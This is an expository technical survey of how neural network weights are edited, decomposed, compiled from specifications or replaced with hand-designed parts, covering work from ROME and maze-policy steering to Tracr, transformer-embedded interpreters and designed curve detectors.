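In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an editor should find where a fact is stored and change it there. They ran causal tracing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

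Tracing didn't predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variance explained by the choice of layer could therefore come from failures at the last layer, and there was little variance at the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured whether edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects unaffected. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used other editing methods.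 In all these tests, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained.

They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what several others add. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact.

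A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the network stored the fact at the edited layer. Causal tracing helped Meng and colleagues choose which type of component to edit, and at which position in the prompt, but it doesn't help choose the layer for a particular fact. Some later users of ROME skip causal tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments in language models, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

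Hase and colleagues studied simple facts in models with up to 6 billion parameters, so their result may not extend to procedures. The eigenvalue edit requires accurate directions. If l is slightly wrong, l·s is no longer zero for the other eigenvectors, and the edit disturbs other memories.

ROME's formula also implies side effects. An edit changes the matrix's output for any other key k by Λ((C⁻¹k*)·k), which is zero only if (C⁻¹k*)·k is zero. One such change may be too small to notice, but a thousand edits to the same matrix would add a thousand of them. The search for v* uses a sample of inputs on which the model's output should stay the same, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes, but this can only guard against the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

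### Moving the goal of a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect a procedure by changing its target. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to move through mazes to reach cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Predictions based on three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes divide, were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

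About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels had high activations near the cheese. They replaced those channels' activations with the ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels also carry a little information besides the cheese's location.

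Next, Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to 5.5. The network often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The effect was weaker for places far from the usual route to the top right. The researchers averaged the probability of each correct step on the way to a target. This average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would walk ten steps straight to its target only about 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either intervention, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

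A "cheese vector" is the difference between a maze-solving network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If each vector controlled the strength of a goal, both adding and subtracting it should have changed the network's behaviour.

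All these interventions temporarily changed activations. They altered the information about where the cheese was but not the steps that turn this information into a route. The experiment shows that one can partly redirect a learned procedure by changing its inputs, without understanding the rest of it.

### Retargeting a search process

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed doing something similar to make advanced AI systems safe, an idea known as "retargeting the search". A route planner takes the destination as an input, so the same program can plan a route to anywhere. If a trained network contains a general search process of this kind, engineers might be able to change what it searches for. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* sets the proposal out in three steps:

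1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to aim for, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

This approach is attractive because engineers could point to a concept the network has already learned instead of specifying human values themselves.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* accepts that a network might have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but objects that they could be very fuzzy. This would matter more if a concept were the target of a search than if it were used only for description, because a powerful search looks for extreme cases, where a vague concept is least reliable. The network would also need to learn the concept before becoming dangerous.

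A second objection is that the network may not contain a general search process. Chess programs combine search with heuristics and tables that are useful only for winning. An engineer who wanted such a program to keep as many pawns as possible could change the goal, but would lose most of what makes the program strong. A trained network might similarly rely on many heuristics that each suit one goal. Defenders of the proposal reply that a capable system constantly faces new subproblems, so it needs a general way to generate heuristics for whatever it is trying to do. They add that many of its heuristics will concern the environment rather than any particular goal.

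The proposal also needs very good interpretability tools. Retargeting gains little from a partly identified search process, and a mistake in identifying the target concept or connecting the search to it could give the system a wrong goal. Some other safety methods benefit from partial knowledge. For instance, a second AI system could point out that a model is representing something dangerous, even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

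The maze network gives limited support to both sides. Researchers could find and change its internal representation of the target, as Wentworth's proposal requires. But that representation occupied at least 11 channels, and the network had a second goal, the top-right corner, which guided its behavior instead under certain conditions. Mini and colleagues also did not show that the network finds its way by searching.

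### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Editing would be easier if engineers could divide a network's weights into parts that each did one job. The two-unit example already allows this:

W = 0.9 × [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + 0.5 × [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

Each term controls one memory, and the edit changes an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1. But splitting a matrix by its eigenvalues gives at most as many parts as the matrix has rows, and a network in superposition can have more mechanisms than that. This method also leaves out the nonlinear steps between matrices.

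Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead train a program to find the parts. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components with three properties:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, meaning that it has a low rank and involves few layers.

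The second property assumes that a mechanism matters only for some inputs. If a network uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, removing that mechanism should make no difference when the text is about something else. A component may span several layers, so it can capture mechanisms that don't correspond to individual neurons or attention heads.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. According to Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team developed it, the method needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), restricts each part to a rank-one piece of a single matrix. It randomly weakens the pieces that seem unnecessary to test whether the network needs them. Goodfire describes SPD as far more stable than earlier methods, which were too brittle and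 computationally demanding to use beyond toy models.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used SPD to remove facts from GPT-2 small. They decomposed the model on just two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP, one piece was active only for "Woods", one for the end of "Kobe" and one for "Bryant". Suppressing the "Woods" piece in the original model made "golf" much less likely and hardly affected the basketball sentence. For Bryant, they had to suppress both the "Kobe" and "Bryant" pieces to get the full effect, probably because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball.

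When asked about the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods". The edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete. Someone who wanted to delete the information, for privacy or safety, would have to find and remove both links.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. SPD weakens the supposedly unnecessary pieces at random, whereas VPD searches for the combination of weakenings that changes the output most. If the output barely changes even then, the pieces are unnecessary on that input. The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces.

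They then edited a rule by hand. One piece recognised the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". Write it as u vᵀ, where v picks out inputs that contain eyes and u is what the piece adds to the output. Replacing u with the direction for the letter "o" gives

W′ = W + (u′ − u) vᵀ

The edited model completed all emoticons as shocked faces. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the edit took no further training. Its side effects were small and similar to those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still did somewhat better. This is closer to editing a procedure than ROME is, because one change altered the model's response to a whole class of inputs. However, the procedure is very simple, with one condition and one result.

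The pieces may also help direct ordinary training. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an informal hackathon study, fine-tuned selected pieces of the same model. Results improved once training was limited to the piece whose description mentioned only German.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Goodfire is more cautious in its summary and expects the technique to need further changes. GPT-J is small by current standards, but it has about 90 times as many parameters as the model the researchers decomposed, so for now their optimism is based on the trend from APD to VPD.

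### Why edits fail

**Shared components.** Editing a component that does several jobs changes all of them. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one piece of an attention layer was necessary on 96.7% of tokens. It helps heads attend to the previous word and to earlier punctuation. Another piece responds to women's names and to various other contexts, perhaps including scientific text. Changing that piece to alter the model's pronouns might therefore damage the model's output on physics.

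A rank-one edit's immediate effect on an input x is proportional to the dot product of the edit's row with x. An engineer can therefore find the passages that the edit immediately affects most by calculating this product over a large body of text and listing where it is largest. If many of these passages are unrelated to the edit's purpose, the engineer needs a different row. The calculation doesn't cover what later layers do with the change.

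A network may have several pathways that do the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues found two overlapping detectors for phrases such as "it is", one of which also responds to "there is". Changing only one would probably leave part of the behaviour in place. If either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, removing just one has no effect, so an engineer who tests components one at a time before editing will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

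**Incomplete accounts.** An engineer may find a real circuit and still miss most of what the network uses. Given "The princess lost", the decomposed model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of only six pieces that raised this to 0.895 when they removed everything else. The circuit also made sense, since one path carried the information that a princess is female and the other that a verb like "lost" often comes before a pronoun.

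Weakening the pieces outside the six-piece circuit in the most harmful combination reduced the probability to below 0.0005. Removing all of those pieces had been harmless only because their effects largely cancelled out. A circuit selected to withstand this test had 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. An engineer who relied on the six-piece circuit would think it safe to edit anything else in the model, but some of those edits would destroy the prediction.

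## Constructing weights from a specification

Engineers who choose every weight know what each one is for, so changing one is unlikely to disrupt a function they didn't know it had. The main methods for constructing recurrent networks this way predate transformers and came from neuroscience.

### Encode, decode, feed back

Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out the Neural Engineering Framework in a 2003 book. It is a recipe for making a group of model neurons hold a variable x and change it in a chosen way:

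1. **Encode.** Give each neuron an encoding weight eᵢ and a bias bᵢ, often at random, so that its activity is aᵢ = G(eᵢx + bᵢ), where G is the neuron's nonlinear response.
2. **Decode.** Find output weights dᵢ that make the sum of dᵢaᵢ as close as possible to x, or to some function of x, over a range of sample values. This is a least-squares problem, so solving one set of linear equations gives the answer.
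3. **Feed back.** Send a decoded value y back into the neurons as input. Synapses smooth their input with a time constant τ, so x follows τ dx/dt = −x + y. Choosing y = x + τF(x) gives dx/dt = F(x), where F can be any dynamics that the neurons can decode well enough.

Suppose one ReLU neuron has activity max(0, x) and another has max(0, −x). Subtracting the second from the first gives x, and adding them gives |x|. They can't produce x², because every weighted sum of the two is a pair of straight lines that meet at x = 0. Adding neurons with different biases adds more corners, so the sum can approximate x² more closely.

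To turn the pair into a memory, set F to zero and feed back x itself. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is eᵢdⱼ, which gives

W = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

If x is 0.4, the activities are 0.4 and 0, the feedback is 0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLUs turn this back into 0.4 and 0. The same happens for any other x, so this is a line attractor, built without training.

With a less convenient response function, the decoded value is slightly wrong, and the feedback makes the stored value drift. If the decoded value is 1% too small, then dx/dt = −0.01x/τ, so with τ = 0.1 seconds the memory fades with a time constant of 10 seconds.

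### Placing attractors with low-rank weights

The matrix of weights eᵢdⱼ is a column times a row, so it has rank one however many neurons there are. A thousand neurons that hold one number have a million recurrent weights, but the thousand values of eᵢ and the thousand values of dⱼ determine them all. Neurons that hold R variables need a weight matrix of rank R.

Low-rank weights can also store chosen patterns, as in the networks that John Hopfield described in 1982. Let m be a list of N entries, each +1 or −1, and let the network update by h → tanh(Wh) with

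W = (w/N) m mᵀ

After one step from any starting state, h is a multiple of m, so h = sm for some number s. Each later step replaces s with tanh(ws), so the N units together behave like the one-unit network from the section on fixed points. The two stable states are at 0.9m and −0.9m when tanh(0.9w) = 0.9, which gives w ≈ 1.64.

Adding a second term of the same form stores a second pattern that differs from the first in exactly half the units. The network then has four stable states, which are the two patterns and their negatives. With many patterns, mixtures of them can also become stable, so a designer has to check for unintended attractors.

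Spreading the memory over many units lets it survive the failure of some of them. If a fraction f of the units fails, w effectively becomes w(1 − f), and the memory survives as long as this stays above 1. With w = 1.64, up to 38% of the units can fail, although the stored value shrinks as they do.

### Programming a random network

In the Neural Engineering Framework, the designer samples the neurons' activities in order to fit the decoders. Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, calculate the output weights without any samples. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random internal weights, in which only the output weights W are chosen. Its state r follows

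(1/γ) dr/dt = −r + g(Ar + Bx + d)

where x is the input, A, B and d are random, g is a function such as tanh, and γ sets the speed. The output is Wr.

The method has four steps:

1. Linearize the network's response to its own state around an operating point, but keep the nonlinear effect of the input.
2. Solve the resulting linear system. This gives each unit's activity as a formula in x and its rates of change.
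3. Expand the formulas into polynomials. Each unit now has a row of coefficients, which state how much of 1, x, x², dx/dt and so on its activity contains. Stack the rows into a matrix R.
4. Write the desired output as a row of coefficients O, and solve WR = O as closely as possible.

Suppose we want the output x² from three units that respond instantly and have no connections between them. Let their activities be tanh(x + d), tanh(−x + d) and tanh(d), with d chosen so that tanh(d) = 0.5. The coefficients are

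| Unit | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The target row is (0, 0, 1), and the weights −4/3, −4/3 and 8/3 produce it exactly. At x = 0.2 the network outputs 0.0393 instead of 0.04. At x = 1 it outputs 0.68 instead of 1, because the expansion ignores higher powers of x. Fitting the same three units at x = 0 and x = 1 would keep the error to about 0.1 over the whole range, but the network would be less accurate near zero. Calculating the weights from an expansion therefore avoids sampling but makes the network less accurate far from the operating point.

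For feedback, g(Ar + Bx + d) equals r + (1/γ) dr/dt, so Kim and Bassett expand g instead of r and solve for the W that turns it into x + F(x)/γ. Feeding the output back in place of the input then gives dx/dt = F(x). This is the third step of the Neural Engineering Framework again, with 1/γ as τ. The recurrent weights become A + BW, where the rank of the added term BW is at most the number of variables in x.

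### What Kim and Bassett built

One network of 5,000 units adds, subtracts or multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices. Two constant inputs select the operation by moving the network to a different operating point, where the same W yields a different function. Another network solves least-squares problems. In effect, it feeds x − Mᵀ(Mx − b) back as the new x, so x stops changing only when Mᵀ(Mx − b) is zero, which is the condition for the least-squares solution of Mx = b. The network's answer is this fixed point, as in the looped transformers that settle.

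Kim and Bassett built a 400-unit network that stores four chaotic systems and runs whichever one the control inputs select. Their 1,000-unit network simulates a 12-unit network that is simulating a chaotic system. They also made logic gates of 30 units each and wired them into a binary adder, a one-bit memory and an oscillator.

Their largest program is a version of the video game Pong in 400 units. The ball has to reverse abruptly at a wall, although the network changes smoothly. They gave the wall a contact variable c that follows

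dc/dt = ac³ + (x − x_wall)c

with a negative. While the ball is left of the wall, c = 0 is stable. Once the ball passes the wall, zero becomes unstable and c moves to a new value, which flips a one-bit memory that holds the ball's direction. The ball's position does here what raising w from 0.9 to 1.1 did in the one-unit network.

In the matrix and equation examples, the typical error was 1% or less. Kim and Bassett tested the linearization on 1,000-unit networks with random weights of different strengths. Its error stayed below 1% until the largest eigenvalue of A reached a magnitude of about 0.42, the top of the range they tried. But the networks they programmed used a magnitude of 0.01 or 0, so nearly all the recurrence in them came from the designed feedback. They name the linear approximation as a main limitation because the state has to stay fairly close to its operating point.

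They later claimed that the expansion can also be used in reverse, to read what an existing network computes. They trained a random network's output weights on example signals to remove slow components, then multiplied the trained W by R. The resulting coefficients closely matched those of the correct filter. This was an easy test because training had changed only the output weights, the filter was linear, and the right variables for the expansion were the inputs. In the sentiment networks, training also set the recurrent weights, and the variable of interest was a running score that analysts first had to find.

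### Compiling a token counter

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that people have so far compiled programs into transformers mechanically or by hand. Some researchers call this work neural compilation, and the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) traces it back to RASP. The first paper also covers language models that write weights, which a later section discusses.

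The RASP compiler in *Tracr* is the work of Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their running example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

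The compiler first draws the program as a graph of which operations depend on which results. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. Next it translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. An MLP for discrete values is a lookup table. In an attention head, the weights that compute attention scores carry out the select operation, and the weights that copy information carry out the aggregate operation.

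The remaining steps assign these parts to layers, give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and fill in the matrices. In the token counter, the stream has 14 dimensions: twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP reads the dimension for the token "x" and writes 1 to is_x. An attention head then gives equal weight to all positions so far, averages is_x over them, and writes the result to frac_prevs.

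Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that should select nothing must still attend to something. The compiled models start every text with a special token that such a head can attend to harmlessly. Attention also never gives a position exactly zero weight, but large model weights make the attention to unselected positions negligible by widening the gaps between scores. For example, if a head should select one position out of ten and that position scores 10 higher than the others, the other nine receive 0.04% of the attention in total.

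The compiler handled every task in the original RASP paper, though some programs needed small changes. It doesn't support layer normalization or selectors joined by "and" or "or". Sorting a list with repeated numbers needs such a selector, so Lindner and colleagues instead make the numbers distinct by adding a small multiple of each number's position to it.

Compiled models grow with the maximum length of their input because every discrete value needs a table entry. For example, the RASP parity program from the section on executable code needs a table of remainders with 101 entries to handle strings of up to 100 bits. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built counter avoids the table but has a different problem with long strings.

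These models, which do simple tasks such as counting tokens, are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers already know the algorithm a tool should find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes two later collections for this purpose, one of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 generated and one of 86 programs with compiled transformers. The language and compiler in *ALTA* are meant to help researchers tell whether a transformer fails at a task because of its training or its architecture.

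### A computer inside a transformer

Compiling each program separately gives one network per program. The alternative is to build a single network that runs any program supplied as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* does this by running a fixed number of layers in a loop. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory, and each pass through the layers executes one step.

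A computer built from a network's weights can run on a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to another place in the program if the result is zero or negative. Any ordinary program can be written as a long list of SUBLEQ instructions. *Loom* (2026), which presents its own constructed computer, notes that 23 layers of ReLU MLPs can do the same job without attention.

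*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) puts an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format to which programmers can compile languages such as C, inside a transformer. According to *Loom*, the transformer has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads that each work in two dimensions. It takes the program as input tokens and writes out a record of the execution token by token.

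To run a program, the transformer has to fetch values from memory by address. austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, an attempt to validate the claims, explains that the heads do this by placing addresses on a parabola. One way to write it is to give the entry at address j the key (2j, −j²) and to look up address i with the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

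which is largest when j = i. Looking up address 3 gives address 3 a score of 9 and addresses 2 and 4 a score of 8. Because the keys lie on a convex curve, a program can find the highest score in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, instead of checking them all. Percepta, the company behind the work, claims more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, in the announcement quoted in *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference*.

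The right address always scores 1 higher than its neighbours, however large the scores become. Standard 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096 squared, so a straightforward version of this lookup could start to confuse neighbouring addresses at around address 4,000. A longer-running program would need more precise numbers or a different encoding.

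### A processor and a story writer in Qwen

Others have added constructed layers to an existing model. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, a project by Divyansh Agrawal that compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. An extension called QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing network as a C program, but it is extremely slow because the model has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

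Chawla and Dhiman skipped the processor and compiled a story-writing network directly, so that one token of the larger model produces one character. They had to train the small network under restrictions that made it compilable. Each hidden neuron adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the total z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can compute this exactly:

relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

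If z is two above the threshold, the formula gives 3 − 2 = 1, and if z is one below it, both terms are zero. Qwen uses a 16-bit number format that can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256. When z − θ = 257, the formula should give 258 − 257 = 1, but the format rounds 257 to 256, so the result is 2. Chawla and Dhiman therefore limited the range of every sum so that at least one form of the formula is always exact.

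The compiled network matched a separate whole-number version in runs of 300 characters. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smaller model used for most tests, behaved almost as before on ordinary text, with 15 of 16 test continuations unchanged. The restrictions made the stories worse, though. The compiled network needed 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the network that QwenPU runs, and its stories become inconsistent about who is who within a few sentences. Chawla and Dhiman don't claim that any of this beats running a small model separately.

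### The smallest adder

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One category is for trained weights and the other for weights that people set by hand. He started it after asking two AI coding agents to train a small adder. As of April 2026, the results were

| Adder | Parameters | Accuracy on 10,000 sums |
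|---|---|---|
| Trained by Claude Code at the start | 6,080 | 100% |
| Trained by Codex at the start | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry | 62 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-coded entry | 10 | 100% |

The contest counts a number once, even if the network uses it many times, and doesn't count fixed position codes. *TinyAdder*, a hand-coded entry with 36 parameters, also counts a direct copy from one place to another as zero parameters. So the ten parameters are the distinct numbers that the builder had to choose, and the matrices contain more than ten entries.

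*TinyAdder* hand-codes a network whose attention weights change by a factor of ten with each step of distance, the same ratio as between neighbouring decimal places. A head that averages digits with these weights in effect reads the digits as a decimal number. Checking for a carry then only requires comparing a sum with 1. When adding 47 and 85, the tens column carries because 0.47 + 0.85 is more than 1.

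This trick depends on very precise arithmetic. The sum of 4,999,999,999 and 5,000,000,000 has ten digits, but adding 1 to that sum gives a number with eleven, so the comparison has to detect a difference of one part in ten billion. Standard 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits, and *TinyAdder* uses 64-bit ones.

Papailiopoulos's explanation for the gap between 10 and 62 is that gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find a hand-coded solution. That is plausible, but contestants kept improving both records, so their ratio doesn't measure anything fixed.

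### Constructed and trained weights compared

Constructed networks can be much smaller or much larger than trained ones, depending on what their builders care about. The compiled token counter has four layers, but the first and last do nothing because the architecture always starts with attention and the program starts with an MLP. Chawla and Dhiman's combined model is 18.1 GB, or about nine billion numbers at two bytes each. Qwen accounts for only 0.8 billion of them, and the story network has 5.7 million nonzero weights. Most of the rest must be padding, since the compiled part needs a residual stream more than five times as wide as Qwen's.

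A compiler that gives each variable its own directions produces matrices that are mostly zeros, while gradient training tends to mix variables in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more like trained ones by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the projection into the smaller stream. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, as trained networks do.

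*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* lists several ways in which compiled models remain unrealistic, including all-or-nothing attention, surplus layers and unusually wide embeddings. An interpretability tool that works on them may fail on a trained network. A trained network can also use a different algorithm from the compiled one. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in RASP programs with those in transformers trained on the same tasks, and that the patterns matched only partly for string reversal.

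Constructed networks tolerate noise better when they spread a variable over many units than when they depend on exact values. The low-rank memory still works after losing some of its units, whereas rounding alone can break a parabolic lookup, a threshold unit or a decimal carry. Random changes to the weights could break them too. Gradient training starts from random weights and takes many small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to find solutions that work only at one precise setting. None of these works measures constructed and trained networks under the same noise, so this comparison is inferred from how the designs work.

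Near-perfect attention makes it hard to write a rough algorithm into the weights and then improve it by training, because the gradients become very small. An attention weight p changes with its score at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when attention is split evenly between two positions, but about 0.0004 in the earlier example, where the leak was 0.04%, so the gradient is some 600 times smaller. Threshold units are also hard to train. Their output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient there is zero, and Chawla and Dhiman had to use an artificial gradient to train theirs.

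Even when training gets started, it may replace the algorithm with another one, because the loss measures only outputs. To address this, the 86 compiled transformers were also trained to match the effects of interchange interventions, which keeps the compressed model's variables in line with those of the original.

### Somebody has to know the algorithm

All these constructions require someone who can already write the procedure down. That is easy for sorting, adding and playing Pong, but nobody can write a RASP program that recognizes sarcasm, and language models are useful mainly for tasks of that kind. Even the story writer inside Qwen had to learn its weights from examples before Chawla and Dhiman could compile them.

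*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* proposes giving a language model a built-in library of compiled operations, so that it doesn't have to learn common algorithms from scratch. The model would still need to learn when to use these operations.

Another approach is to train the compiler. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), a user describes a task in ordinary language. A language model restates the description and adds a few examples, and a second, trained model turns both into a small adapter. The adapter is a set of extra weights that attaches to a frozen model and makes it do the task. This method doesn't require a known algorithm for the task, but it loses the main benefit of construction, because nobody can state what procedure the adapter's weights carry out.

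In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained one network to write the weights of another that adds modulo any prime p the user requests. They report nearly perfect results for primes used in training, but claim only nontrivial generalization to new primes. Someone who knows the Clock algorithm can do better by calculating its cosines and sines directly, which works for every p.

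## Replacing a trained component with a designed one

Engineers can also remove a learned part of a trained network, insert one designed from an explanation of what the original does, and measure how much performance recovers. When used as a repair, this gives the network a part whose weights all have a known purpose. It also tests the explanation harder than ablation or patching does, because the replacement has to do everything the original did, including anything the explanation left out.

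A simple measure of success is

share recovered = (replaced − removed) / (original − removed)

If accuracy is 90% in the original network, 70% with the part removed and 85% with the replacement, the replacement recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points lost, or 75%. This measure means little when removing the part hardly lowers accuracy, because almost any substitute would then pass.

The source of the replacement's numbers also matters. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas fitted to those neurons, and fitting can capture details that the account doesn't explain. Someone who sets the weights without looking at the originals can't pick up details this way.

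### Hand-written curve detectors

Researchers at OpenAI replaced part of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, with a component they designed. The network's early layers are convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights to every patch of the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Ten neurons in one of these layers respond to curves, each at a different orientation.

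*Curve Detectors* explains that the researchers chose curves because artificial curves are easy to generate and because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond first-layer edge detectors, which most people accept exist. In their account, the first layer detects edges at various angles, the next layers combine edges into lines and rough curves, and a further layer combines those into curves. At each stage, a detector has positive weights for the smaller shapes that lie along its own outline.

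On the left, a simplified arch detector adds 1 for a line that rises to the right and subtracts 1 for a line that falls. On the right it does the opposite, and in the centre it adds 1 for a horizontal line. It then subtracts 1 from the total and passes the result through a ReLU.

| Shape | Left | Centre | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Horizontal line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
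| Bowl | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Rotating the whole pattern gives a detector for another orientation, so one description covers the entire family.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build the detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. Chris Olah, one of the team, wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters in all. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the result as a "clean room" reimplementation, a term for rewriting a program without looking at its code.

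The team then showed artificial curves to the learned and hand-written detectors. The two sets responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors handled colours and textures less well, which matters because a curve in a photograph is often the border between two colours or two textures.

We can't infer from similar responses to drawings how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-written detectors in place of its own. Later layers are tuned to activations on a certain scale. If a later neuron becomes active only when a curve detector's output exceeds 2, and the hand-written detector never exceeds 1, the transplant will fail even though the detector identifies every curve correctly. An engineer would have to match the scales before attributing any remaining loss of accuracy to errors in the account of how the trained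 detectors work.

The engineer should look at particular errors as well as overall accuracy. When Olah's team removed InceptionV1's detector for animal heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A poor substitute for one detector might do similarly narrow damage, which overall accuracy could hide.

Another problem is that a network without its ten curve neurons can probably still detect some curves, which could make a poor replacement look better than it is. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features at a time, and found curve detectors outside the well-known family that can't be seen by examining single neurons. *Zoom In*, which set out the claims behind this research, had already allowed for such cases by defining a feature as a direction that may combine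 several neurons.

### An attention layer that learns from its input

Researchers can also compare a designed component with a learned one weight by weight. The clearest example concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose that the transformer may do this by running gradient descent on those examples as it processes them.

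They began by constructing an attention layer that does so. The input contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule y = Wx, and then a new x whose y the layer has to predict. Suppose we fit W by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from W = 0. After one step with learning rate η,

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for the new x is

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier answers, which is what an attention head computes. The head extracts yᵢ from each earlier position and weights it by the dot product of the new x with xᵢ. Ordinary attention would then apply softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues omit this step, which gives what is called linear attention.

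Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x and the examples are (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1). With η = 1, the prediction for x = 0.4 is

½ × [2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2)] = 0.5

The right answer is 0.8, so a single step gets only part of the way. A learning rate of 1.6 would give exactly 0.8 here. But if both examples were at x = 1, the same rate would give W = 3.2 instead of 2. The layer's weights set one learning rate for all tasks, so training has to find one that works well on average.

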